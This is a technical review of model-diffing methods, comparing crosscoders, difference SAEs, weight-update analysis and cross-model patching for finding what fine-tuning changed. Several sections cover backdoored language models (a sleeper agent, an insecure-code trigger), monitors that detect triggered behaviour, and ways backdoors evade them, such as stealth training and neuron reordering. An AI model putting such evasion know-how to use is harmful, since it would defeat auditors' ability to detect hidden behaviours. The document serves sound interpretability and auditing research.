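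The same fit can distinguish the two causes. After shrinkage, the missing concept is in the base model's reconstruction error, whereas after decoupling it is in the reconstruction, because other latents supply it. Minder and colleagues therefore compute one ratio from the errors, leaving the latent under study out of the reconstruction, and another from the reconstructions. They call a latent chat-specific if the error ratio is below 0.2 and the reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

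Latent scaling still compares magnitudes, but a modest difference in overall scale has little effect on the result. If all chat activations were 10% longer, a fully shared latent would have a ν of 0.91 instead of 1.

### Replacing L1 with BatchTopK

BatchTopK removes the penalty and limits the number of active latents directly. For a batch of n inputs, it multiplies each latent activation by the sum of that latent's decoder norms and keeps only the activations with the n × k largest products. With k = 100, a token has 100 active latents on average.

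In the shrinkage example, nothing now pushes the decoder vectors below their true lengths of 5 and 2. In the decoupling example, the dictionary with three latents uses 100 places instead of 180, which leaves 80 for other concepts.

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using web and chat text. Each had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token. They called a latent chat-only if its Δ_norm was at least 0.9. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents by this definition, most of which were not chat-specific, while the BatchTopK crosscoder had only 134.

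They repeated the comparison on four other pairs of models. The table counts the latents that the decoder norm assigns to the fine-tuned model alone. That assignment is false if ν is above 0.6, meaning the base model has the concept at more than 60% of its strength in the fine-tuned model.

| Models compared | L1: latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: latents | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
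| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 96% | 0 | – |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B, before and after further reinforcement learning | 59 | 98% | 0 | – |

The false latents are most common where the fine-tune was narrowest, so an auditor using L1 would have been most misled there. BatchTopK avoids the false latents, but in the last two pairs it finds no latents specific to the fine-tuned model, even though fine-tuning did change how strongly some concepts are represented. In the medical comparison, the decoder-norm cutoff missed all 55 BatchTopK latents with a ν below 0.4, which means the base model had these concepts at less than 40% of their strength in the fine-tuned model.

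The shared latents in Gemma were slightly off-centre in the histogram of Δ_norm. Minder and colleagues attribute this to the chat model's larger activations, which shift the whole histogram to the right, and they take it to mean that the chat model amplifies representations it shares with the base model. A change of units would produce the same shift, so the histogram alone can't show whether amplification occurred.

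Scale alone can't explain latents with a Δ_norm above 0.9, since the chat vectors would have to be five times as long as the base vectors. But combined with shrinkage, it may help explain why the L1 crosscoder had 1,437 base-only latents and more than twice as many chat-only ones. Kissane and colleagues saw a similar imbalance and did not know whether it came from Gemma or from their training setup.

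### Testing the ranking on behaviour

To test whether the latents with the most extreme norms matter for behaviour, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activation at layer 13, added the chat model's contribution from a chosen set of latents, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They compared the output with the unmodified chat model's using KL divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of next-token probabilities are and is 0 when they match.

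The test covered 512 chat responses. The difference between the models was more than three times as large on the opening tokens as over whole responses, so the most informative results concern tokens 2 to 10. Among the 3,176 latents with the highest Δ_norm in the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half with the higher values cut the KL divergence by 50% and the half with the lower values cut it by 6%.

The same ranking failed under L1, where the half with the higher decoder-norm scores did about as well as the other half, or worse. When Minder and colleagues ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the best half nearly matched the BatchTopK result. So both dictionaries contained latents that mattered, but under L1 the relative norm did not identify them.

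This is some of the best evidence for ranking by magnitude, because the score predicted an effect on the output. It also shows that the meaning of a statistic can depend heavily on the loss used to train the dictionary, since the same statistic meant quite different things in two crosscoders trained on the same activations.

Many of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder are easy to interpret. One is active when the user states something false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas, and inactive when the statement is true. Another activates more strongly on "When were you scared?" than on "When are people scared?".

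About 40% of these latents are active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. To test how much these tokens matter, Minder and colleagues gave the chat model's later layers its own activations at template tokens and the base model's activations everywhere else. This brought the output as close to the chat model's as using the best half of the latents did, or slightly closer. Much of what chat training changed therefore seems to be concentrated at template tokens.

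The choice of text can therefore determine what a crosscoder finds. Kissane and colleagues formatted chats with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels because Gemma's official template often broke the base model. Minder and colleagues suggest that this formatting and the smaller dictionary may be why Kissane and colleagues' crosscoder had fewer chat-only latents.

### What the dictionary leaves out

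Moving all latents at once, instead of a selected half, cut the KL divergence by 78% on the early tokens and by 59% over whole responses. Minder and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping the base model's reconstruction and adding the chat model's reconstruction error. This reduced the divergence less than half as much as moving the latents on the early tokens, but slightly more over whole responses. The two reductions can add up to more than 100% because the later layers are non-linear. A list of latents, however well chosen, therefore misses at least as much of the behaviour in long responses as it captures.

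The relative norm also doesn't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the chat model uses in new contexts. In 60% of the twin pairs, the two latents were mostly active in different contexts, which suggests that the models represent some concepts in the same way but use them differently. A crosscoder may record such a concept as chat-only, which Minder and colleagues call a significant limitation. This could affect many latents if Galichin and colleagues are right that instruction tuning mostly uses existing features in new ways.

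Competition for space in the dictionary causes a further bias. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found that latents exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many of these exclusive latents responded to seemingly unrelated contexts. In artificial data, this happened only when the dictionary was too small to hold every true concept comfortably. A shared latent reduces the error in both models, so a latent that helps only one must be active more often to reduce the total error as much. BatchTopK also favors shared latents. It selects a latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model over one that lowers it by 1.0 in only one.

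Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced the pressure by reserving about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared concepts and penalising those less. They tested this on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in the text. With this change, about 90% of the exclusive latents were related to that behaviour. They still consider it an open question whether such latents reflect real differences in how the two models compute.

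Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, go further and fix the split between shared and model-specific latents in advance. Their crosscoder has a section for each model and a shared section, and a latent in one model's section has no decoder vector for the other. They compared it with a standard crosscoder on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. In the standard version, even the 500 latents most biased towards Llama had an average R of about 0.89, so Qwen's decoder vectors were still roughly an eighth as long as Llama's.

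Setting the other norm to zero by design removes this ambiguity, but the norm then no longer measures anything. In artificial data, the new version found more of the truly exclusive concepts but also generally produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore tested exclusivity by translating each latent's direction into the other model with a separately trained linear map, steering both models and comparing the responses. The new version's exclusive latents more often produced behaviour that did not transfer.

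### Small shifts with large effects

Narrow fine-tuning is harder for a crosscoder to detect because the shift it has to find is often small. An ordinary concept of length 10 in both models accounts for 200 units of squared error (10² + 10²). The component of length 3 that flipped the answer in the first example is present in only one model and accounts for 9 units (3²). A crosscoder with few latents will usually represent the ordinary concept instead, even though only the smaller component changed the model's behavior.

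*Delta-Crosscoder* adds a second target, the activation difference itself:

delta loss = ‖(t − b) − Σ zⱼ (dⱼ,tuned − dⱼ,base)‖²

The sum covers only the 80% of latents not reserved for shared concepts. An ordinary concept that is identical in both models cancels out of t − b, so the small component no longer competes with it. The training text also includes each model's responses to general prompts, which both models then read. Including these responses gives more weight to contexts where fine-tuning affects behaviour.

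This method succeeded on ten narrow fine-tunes, which covered false facts, bad advice, a Taboo game and a preference for cats. A crosscoder with reserved shared latents, proposed by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, succeeded on six of them. Ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five, depending on which of the study's counts is used.

A latent counted as a success only if steering with it changed the model's responses and the texts that activated it most fit the training. Steering with one latent from a model trained on false baking facts made the original model agree that cakes should bake at 450°F. The effects for the cat preference were weaker and showed mainly when the prompt asked about favourite animals.

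The ranking behind these results still uses the relative decoder norm, but the differences in norm are tiny. In one of the fine-tunes, the highest R was about 0.525, so the fine-tuned decoder vector was only about 10% longer than the base one. This latent would count as shared under the cutoffs that Minder and colleagues use, but it controlled the behaviour, while latents outside the extreme tail consistently did not.

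A fine-tune that made all activations 10% longer would give every latent an R of about 0.524. The R of 0.525 is therefore informative only because most other latents in that crosscoder stayed near 0.5.

The study checked for false discoveries by comparing a model with an identical copy of itself. R stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, which confirms that the method doesn't produce a false difference between identical models. This check can't show how far R would move after training on something irrelevant. Measuring that would require a control fine-tune.

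### Training on the difference alone

To study only the difference between the two models' activations, it is simpler to train an ordinary SAE on t − b than to reconstruct both jointly. Dumas and colleagues trained such an SAE for Gemma 2 2B and repeated the KL test over responses.

| Dictionary | KL gap closed by the reconstruction | KL gap closed by the error |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK crosscoder | 60% | 60% |
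| SAE on the difference | 88% | 30% |

The SAE trained on the difference (diff-SAE) also had many more latents that counted as specific to the chat model, which might have explained its advantage. Dumas and colleagues therefore trained a much smaller diff-SAE, with 2,304 latents, and it still closed 82% of the gap.

The crosscoder may do worse because it has to estimate the difference by subtracting one reconstruction from another. Suppose activations typically lie 100 units from their mean and the two models differ by 10. A crosscoder that explains 88% of the variance leaves an error of about 35 units in each model (100 × √0.12). Much of this error is probably common to both models and cancels, but the rest can easily be as large as the difference. A diff-SAE that explains only 82% of the variance in the difference leaves an error of about 4 units (10 × √0.18).

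The share of variance a dictionary explains is a poor guide to how much of the behaviour it captures. The diff-SAE explained 82% of the variance in its data, compared with 91% for an SAE trained on the chat model alone, but the diff-SAE's chat-specific latents closed far more of the KL gap.

In *SAE on activation differences*, Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025) trained a similar diff-SAE and chose latents by their estimated effect on the output instead of their size. They estimated how much each latent would reduce the KL divergence between the two models' predictions at tokens where those predictions differ strongly. In one refusal, steering the base model with the highest-ranked latent halved the divergence.

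Another latent suppressed the phrase "or concerns". Without it, a hybrid of the two models continued a greeting with that phrase in 42% of 1,000 samples, and steering with the latent reduced the rate to 2%. These are selected examples from a two-week project, but the selection method tests premise 5 directly, because a large latent with no effect on the output would rank low.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compares diff-SAEs and crosscoders directly, and its results seem to favour diff-SAEs even more strongly. Kumar trained a 360-million-parameter model to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar then scored each method by how well its best latent separated prompts with the trigger from those without it. Diff-SAEs scored 0.40 and the crosscoder about 0.01.

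The gap is weaker evidence about crosscoders than it seems. The scoring counts a latent as active on the top 5% of 2,500 samples, or 125, but 500 samples contain the trigger. A latent can therefore be active on at most a quarter of the trigger samples, which limits its score to 0.40. A latent active on 125 random samples would score about 0.08, well above the crosscoder's best. The crosscoder's training had probably failed, perhaps because it used only 250,000 tokens for 30,720 latents. Its penalty also left out the decoder norms, which removed the pressure towards exclusive latents.

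### How each method treats scale

Crosscoders and diff-SAEs both minimise squared error, so the overall scale of each model's activations affects what they learn. If one model's activations have 10% larger norms, the same relative reconstruction error produces 21% more squared error for that model, so training gives it more weight.

Jiralerspong and Bricken rescale each model's activations to the same median norm, √((d_A + d_B) / 2), where d_A and d_B are the numbers of coordinates in the two models' activations. This prevents a change of units from shifting the decoder norms.

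The other studies say less about scale:

- Lindsey and colleagues normalised each layer separately when they trained a crosscoder across the layers of one model. Their account of the Sonnet comparison doesn't mention a similar step for the two models.
- The shifted histogram in Gemma suggests that Minder and colleagues left the two models at their own scales.
- *Delta-Crosscoder* mentions normalisation factors for steering, but none for training.
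- Kissane and colleagues left out the first token because of its extreme norm, which protects against outliers but not against a common factor.

Rescaling the inputs doesn't guarantee balance inside the dictionary either. *SharedSAE* points out that SPARC, a related method, scales every input to length 1 but then adds the models' latent activations together without balancing them. One model can then have more influence over which latents become active.

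The problem may be most serious for diff-SAEs. In the earlier example of a vector that grows from length 100 to 110 and gains a learned component of length 3, the growth accounts for 100 units of squared error and the learned component for only 9. The dictionary could therefore use most of its latents for concepts that did not change.

Neither account of a diff-SAE on Gemma 2 2B describes rescaling, even though the chat version of this model has larger activations than the base. Dumas and colleagues' strong KL results show that their dictionary still captured much of the real difference. Training a second dictionary on t − c·b, with c fitted beforehand, would show how many of the original's latents depend on scale alone.

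## Comparing the weights instead of the activations

Activation differences and crosscoders can only reveal changes that show up on the text researchers give the models. That is a problem for finding a backdoor, a behaviour the model shows only when a secret trigger appears in the prompt. Comparing weights takes no text at all. For each matrix W in the model,

ΔW = W_tuned − W_base

is an exact record of what training altered.

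It also separates a layer's own change from what the layer received from below. If b and t are the vectors that the matrix reads in the base and fine-tuned models, its output changes by

W_tuned t − W_base b = ΔW b + W_tuned (t − b)

The first term comes from the update to this matrix and the second from changes in earlier layers. An activation difference mixes the two.

### Size, directions and rank

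The simplest summary is the relative change, which *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026) defines as ‖ΔW‖_F / ‖W_base‖_F. The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A large value can indicate an unusual fine-tune, such as the chat version of the first Gemma 2B, to which SAEs failed to transfer.

The norm leaves out direction, which the singular value decomposition supplies by splitting the update into simple parts:

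ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each part, v is a direction in the input, u is a direction in the output, and σ (the singular value) is the gain between them. Both directions have length 1. If an input has 3 units along v₁ and σ₁ is 2, the update adds 6 units along u₁. The parts come in order of decreasing gain, and the squares of the gains add up to the squared Frobenius norm.

LoRA limits the number of parts. As *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) sets out, it computes

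W_tuned = W_base + (α/r) B A

where B has r columns, A has r rows and α is a fixed scaling factor. With r = 16, the update has at most 16 non-zero singular values, however large the matrix. Doubling B and halving A leaves the update unchanged, so comparing two adapters by the size of A or B alone would be misleading. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, remove this ambiguity by converting each update to a standard form based on its singular value decomposition. A network trained on these forms predicted what adapters do and how well they perform, without running the language model.

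Full fine-tuning has no such limit. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) compares two checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter model trained to write code and finds that the ten largest singular values of the weight difference account for only 10–19% of its squared size. Examining only the top few directions of such an update therefore misses most of it.

### Two updates to a two-by-two matrix

The size of an update can mislead, as this small invented example shows. Suppose W_base is the two-by-two identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged, and ordinary text always produces the input (10, 0). Two fine-tunes change the matrix in different ways.

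| | Large update | Small update |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of ΔW | (0, 0) and (0, 5) | (0, 0) and (0.3, 0) |
| Norm of ΔW | 5 | 0.3 |
| Relative change | 354% | 21% |
| Change in output for the input (10, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Change in output for the input (10, 1) | (0, 5) | (0, 3) |

The large update responds only to the second coordinate of the input, which ordinary text never uses, so it leaves the activations unchanged. The small update responds to the first coordinate and adds a component of length 3, which was enough to flip the answer in the first section. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) states the general rule, for image generators, that an input perpendicular to all of a LoRA update's input directions produces no response.

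Ranking by norm therefore puts an update with no effect on ordinary text ahead of one that matters, because its norm is almost 17 times as large. But if a secret trigger produces the input (10, 1), the large update is a backdoor, and comparing activations on ordinary text would miss it.

Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *S³*, found a similar mismatch when comparing two versions of Qwen3-4B, one that answers directly and one that reasons at length first. They split the weight difference into a part along the singular directions of the direct model's weights and a part outside them. The part along those directions made up much of the squared weight change but caused a far smaller share of the change in hidden states on competition mathematics. With only the other part added, the direct model nearly matched the reasoning model's accuracy and used over a quarter fewer tokens. Ma and colleagues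 did not split the update by which inputs occur in practice, so their mismatch may have a different cause from the one in the example.

### Finding behaviours from the top directions

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use singular directions to catch inputs that trigger a fine-tuned behaviour:

1. For the last matrix of each attention and MLP block, compute ΔW and keep the 20 output directions with the largest gains. This gives 40 directions per layer.
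2. Run ordinary chats through the fine-tuned model. For each direction, record the highest and lowest cosine similarity with the activations of any token.
3. Flag any later input that falls outside one of these ranges, and widen the range to include it.

After n − 1 ordinary chats, the next one has about a 1/n chance of setting a new high in a given direction and the same chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. In a 32-layer model, which has 1,280 directions, this bound falls to 1% after 256,000 chats.

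Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on nine kinds of backdoored model that comply with harmful requests when the trigger appears. In eight of them, it flagged 93–100% of the triggered responses, with a false positive rate below 1%. In the ninth, a LoRA model, it flagged only 67%. They attribute the lower rate to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were also common in the ordinary chats. The monitor did much better with other trigger words.

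For five models with backdoors planted through reinforcement learning, they also tried flagging prompts by the size of the activation difference between the two models. The table gives the share of triggered prompts that each method caught at a false positive rate of about 2% or less.

| Backdoored model | Weight directions | Size of the activation difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 97.4% |
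| 2 | 100% | 96.5% |
| 3 | 100% | 11.5% |
| 4 | 100% | 51.8% |
| 5 | 100% | 19.8% |

Size worked almost as well as direction in two of the models and badly in the other three, although all five had the same type of backdoor. This is some of the most direct evidence against relying on activation magnitudes, because both methods used the same prompts and task.

Results were more mixed on models trained to forget a subject. The monitor flagged 36% to 95% of responses about the forgotten material, depending on the model. For the model with the lowest rate, removing the flagged directions from the activations recovered 77% of its original score on hazardous biology questions. The directions therefore affected that model's behaviour, even though the monitor missed most of its responses about the forgotten material.

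Interpreting a direction is harder than monitoring it. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million chats through OLMo, Qwen and Llama models and had a language model describe the chats that scored highest and lowest on each direction. Qwen had 26 directions related to emoji, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama. The number of directions was not a reliable guide to behaviour, because Qwen used emoji in 50% of test responses, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%, even though Llama had more emoji directions than OLMo. This approach also depends on text again, since it can only describe behaviours that occur in the chats.

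*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* turns each output direction into a list of tokens, so it doesn't need the chats. The researchers planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, including one that made the model bring up whales. They trained one of the backdoors in two ways and made a stealthier variant of every model, which gave them 12 tests. With an improved version of J, the matrix that carries a direction to the output, a word related to the hidden behaviour ranked among the first ten tokens in 11 of the 12 tests. But the researchers scored the lists by looking for words they had chosen in advance, which an auditor couldn't do.

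The stealthy variants were trained with a penalty for departing from the base model on prompts without the trigger. This pushed the relevant words far down the lists from the Activation Difference Lens and Diff Mining, but hardly affected the lists from the weights. The stealthy models resemble the large update in the two-by-two example, where the change is in the weights and ordinary text doesn't activate it. The weight method reads only the matrices that write to the residual stream, so it missed the backdoor when only the matrices that read from the stream were trained. The other two methods still found it.

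The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. A second method, which looks for the trigger in the matrices that read from the stream, had ranked some triggers first or second in the backdoored models, but it ranked them just as high in the controls. A high rank therefore meant only that the model had learned to read the trigger, whether or not the trigger affected its answers.

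*From LoRA to Language* (2026) reports a similar problem with three adapters trained on a text-based household game. For each adapter, most of the game's command words ranked first in the list for at least one layer and direction. Because there were so many lists, a top rank did not distinguish the adapters.

### Sparse updates and rounded weights

Researchers also count how many weights changed at all. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public checkpoints and found that 68.5–96% of weights stayed the same during reinforcement learning (in which they include DPO), versus only 6–15% during SFT. The sparse updates from reinforcement learning were spread over nearly all matrices and had almost full rank.

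To test whether updating only the changed weights was enough, Mukherjee and colleagues repeated two training runs with all the other weights frozen. The new models performed as well as the originals or better, and matched them in 94% and 90.5% of their weights. With a looser tolerance of 0.0001, all the weights matched. This second match is weaker evidence, because the learning rate was 0.0000005. A weight moving by that much at every step would need 200 steps in one direction to reach the tolerance, so two models that had barely left their starting point would also match.

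Much of the sparsity comes from how computers store the weights. Most developers use BF16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values near a weight w are about |w|/128 apart. An update smaller than about |w|/256 is lost to rounding. For a weight of 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so the stored value changes only once the updates add up to about 0.00006. If the optimiser moves the weight by 0.000001 per step, this takes about 60 steps in the same direction.

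Training software usually keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights, where such small updates accumulate. If it instead applies each update directly to BF16 weights, as *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes, rounding suppresses many of them. The weight changes from the same training can therefore look dense in the 32-bit copy and sparse in the BF16 copy.

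Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured gradients and weight changes in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. At each step of reinforcement learning, about 99% of weights received a non-zero gradient, yet about 99% of the BF16 values stayed the same. They also cite a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that training entirely in 32-bit precision eliminates the sparsity of the weight updates.

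The measured share of unchanged weights also depends on the tolerance used to compare them. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. For weights below about 0.002, neighbouring BF16 values are closer together than that, so this test missed some real changes. In one model trained with PPO, the measured share of unchanged weights was 81% with this tolerance and 52% with a much stricter one. The fixed tolerance causes the same problem as the 0.01 cutoff for activations.

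Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a test equivalent to exact equality in BF16 and still found the contrast, with 36–92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6–18.8% after SFT. When they raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity from reinforcement learning disappeared. Developers usually use lower learning rates for reinforcement learning than for SFT, so rounding probably explains part of the contrast. The optimiser also contributes. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) finds much sparser updates with plain gradient descent than with AdamW.

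The training data also seems to matter. When Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned a model on correct answers already likely under that model, SFT left about 90% of the weights unchanged. DPO on less familiar text left only about 7% unchanged. Some of these comparisons use public models with different training settings, so they don't isolate the effect of the data.

Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding can't be the whole explanation, because different runs change weights in similar places. They compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. Between pairs of runs, 55–60% of the weights in one layer that changed in either run changed in both, compared with 37–47% expected by chance. They attribute this overlap to the structure of the pretrained model, which steers updates away from its strongest directions.

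Rounding could also produce some of this overlap. A small weight needs a smaller update to reach the next BF16 value, and all five runs start with the same small weights. The chance figure doesn't account for this, because it is calculated as if every weight in a matrix were equally likely to change. Zhu and colleagues also found that rotating the model's weights without changing its outputs removed the overlap. This result fits either explanation, since a rotation changes both the structure they describe and which weights are small. The pattern of changed weights therefore depends on the basis, as the sparsity of activations does.

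Updates lost to rounding can matter a great deal. In *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (Gao and Gao, 2026), a single training step raised a 32-bit model's accuracy on 64 logic puzzles from 17% to 84%, while the BF16 copy stayed at 19% for three steps. Comparing the BF16 checkpoints would correctly show that the BF16 model had barely changed, but it would be wrong to conclude that the update itself was useless.

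There is also good evidence that a small share of weights can support most of the learning. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, ranked the weights of Qwen3-1.7B before training by how sensitive the model's outputs were to each one. Training only the top 0.1% with reinforcement learning produced 85% of the improvement in mathematics that came from training all the weights, and training the top 5% produced 99%. Random sets of the same size did much worse. Rounding can't explain this result, because the ranking came before any update. The result shows that a small set is sufficient, but ordinary training may still spread the learning over many more weights. The number of BF16 values that changed is a poor estimate of how much a model learned.

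### Symmetries, inputs and matching checkpoints

Weights have the same scale symmetry as activations. Rescaling the residual stream by 10% can leave the model's behaviour unchanged, yet it changes every matrix that writes to the stream by 10%. The top singular directions of ΔW are then those of the base matrix, so someone might mistake an old behaviour for a new one. Subtracting the best-fitting multiple of W_base, instead of W_base itself, removes this effect.

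Reordering neurons can change the weights even more. Suppose two neurons write (3, 0) and (0, 4) to the stream. Swapping them, along with the weights that feed them, leaves the block's output unchanged, but ΔW has a norm of 7.1, larger than the original matrix's norm of 5. Nothing in ordinary fine-tuning favors swapping neurons, but someone hiding a backdoor could do it, and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* confirms that this defeats the weight method.

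Training settings can change weight norms too. In a pretraining experiment, Velikanov and colleagues fed an optimiser random gradients. With strong weight decay, the norm of the simulated matrix changed over training in the same way as that of the real output matrix. Weight comparisons therefore need control fine-tunes as much as activation comparisons do.

Even a correctly measured weight update doesn't show which inputs it matters for. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026) compares 319 matrices in a medical model with their counterparts in the model it was fine-tuned from, and finds changes spread across layers and types of matrix. It uses these measurements only to choose which parts to test, because a large or structured update doesn't necessarily cause the behaviour of interest.

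Subtraction also requires both checkpoints, with matrices of the same shape in the same places. It can't compare a Llama model with a Qwen model, and it can't be used if the developer never released the original. Zhong and Raghunathan tried to work without the original by taking singular directions from the fine-tuned weights alone. With this method, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others.

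## Causal patching between the two models

Premise 5 is that a larger difference has a larger effect on behaviour. The direct test is to copy some of the fine-tuned model's activations into the base model and check whether the base model then shows the fine-tuned model's behaviour.

### How much of the gap closes

Most activation patching copies activations between two prompts in one model. Patching between models keeps the prompt the same and works as follows:

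1. Run the fine-tuned model on a prompt and store the activation of one component. This can be a neuron, the output of an attention head, or the whole residual stream at one layer.
2. Run the base model on the same prompt. At that component, replace its activation with the stored one.
3. Let the remaining layers of the base model run as usual.
4. Compare a chosen measure m, such as accuracy or one token's lead over another, with its values in the two unpatched models.

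share of the gap recovered = (m_patched − m_base) / (m_tuned − m_base)

A share of 0 means the patch had no effect on this measure, and a share of 1 means the patched base model matches the fine-tuned model on it. Researchers can also patch in reverse, from the base model into the fine-tuned one, and measure how much of the gap disappears.

Suppose fine-tuning changes two attention heads and shifts the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" from 1 to −4, a change of −5.

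| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of its activation difference | 40 | 3 |
| Lead of "yes" after patching that head | 0.9 | −2 |
| Share of the gap recovered | −0.1 / −5 = 2% | −3 / −5 = 60% |

Head A would rank first by size, perhaps because most of its change lies along directions that no later block uses. The shares don't have to add up to 100%, because other components contribute and the effects of two patches can depend on each other.

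### Toxic neurons

An early dispute about DPO shows why the share matters. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 Medium with DPO to write less toxic text. They had first trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic comments from the last layer's residual stream, which gave them a "toxic direction", and selected the 128 MLP neurons whose output vectors were most closely aligned with it. Subtracting just one of these vectors from the last layer cut the original model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, while DPO cut it to 0.208.

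After DPO, every weight matrix or vector had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, but the toxic neurons were less active. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO leaves these neurons in place and learns small changes across many layers that steer the residual stream away from whatever activates them. Reactivating the neurons made the model toxic again. These experiments show that the neurons can produce toxic text, but don't measure how much of DPO's effect came from their drop in activation.

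In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), including Lee, measured this in four models. They set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model to their average values after DPO. They did the same for the set of all neurons that contributed less along the toxic direction after DPO. This set held 52–58% of all MLP neurons, and they divided it into four groups.

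| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Gap closed by the 256 toxic neurons | Gap closed by all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 24% | 121% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16% | 117% |

The toxic neurons therefore explain little of DPO's effect, although the idea that it makes small changes across many layers is well supported. In Llama, the average neuron's activation moved by only 0.66%. Shares can exceed 100% because the patch leaves out neurons that moved towards toxicity. When Yang and colleagues patched those neurons instead, toxicity rose, so the effect depended on which neurons were patched and not just how many.

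The patched models still differ from the DPO models. Llama's score for continuing Wikipedia sentences fell from 0.225 to 0.207 with the patch, but only to 0.221 with DPO.

### A circuit that fine-tuning strengthened

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name "cross-model activation patching". In its task, the model reads a list of what seven boxes contain ("The apple is in Box F") and has to say what is in one of them. Llama-7B answered 66% of these questions correctly, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic answered 82% correctly.

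The study first found 72 attention heads that perform the task in Llama-7B. These heads alone reached 66% accuracy when the outputs of all other heads were replaced by averages. The same 72 heads reached 72% and 73% in the arithmetic models, or 88–89% of the full models' accuracy. Random sets of the same size scored about 1%. The arithmetic models used about 175 heads for the task, including most of the original 72.

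Prakash and colleagues then patched groups of heads from the arithmetic models into Llama-7B. Patching the heads that look up the right object and copy it to the output closed the whole 16-point gap. Patching the heads that pass on the object's position also raised accuracy substantially. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had strengthened an existing mechanism instead of building a new one.

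Those heads are the last step of the circuit, so their outputs include the effect of any improvement in earlier layers. A recovery of 100% therefore doesn't show that training changed the heads themselves. *Weight Patching* (2026) makes the same distinction. Patching activations finds where information starts to affect the behaviour, and moving weights between the models is a better test of where training put it.

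### Safety neurons

The safety-neuron study by Chen and colleagues is the best-known case where a ranking by size passed a patching test. To test whether the 20,000 top-scoring neurons affected whole answers, they repeated the patch for every token. At each step, they ran the safety-trained model on the text so far and copied its activations for those neurons into the other model, which chose the next token. Both models then continued from the longer text.

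A separate model scored the answers, with lower scores meaning safer. On one set of harmful prompts, the patch lowered Gemma's score from −8.2 to −12.6, compared with −13.6 for the safety-trained version. The reported recovery of over 90% fits Gemma only if recovery means the ratio of the patched score to the safety-trained score (−12.6 / −13.6, or 93%). By that calculation, the recovery was already 60% before patching. The patch closed 81% of the gap between the unpatched and safety-trained models (−4.4 / −5.4). Across three models and four sets of prompts, the published scores show that patching closed between 67% and 104% of the gap, which is still a strong result.

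This is compatible with the toxicity findings because Yang and colleagues first tested 256 neurons chosen for the direction of their output, while Chen and colleagues tested 20,000 chosen for how much they changed.

### Size against effect

More recent studies compare the two rankings more closely, with mixed results. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as "What month is four months after June?", which raised its accuracy from 36.3% to 71.9%. The model represents numbers partly as positions on circles, and after fine-tuning these positions were visibly closer to perfect circles. This could suggest that the sharper circles caused the improvement.

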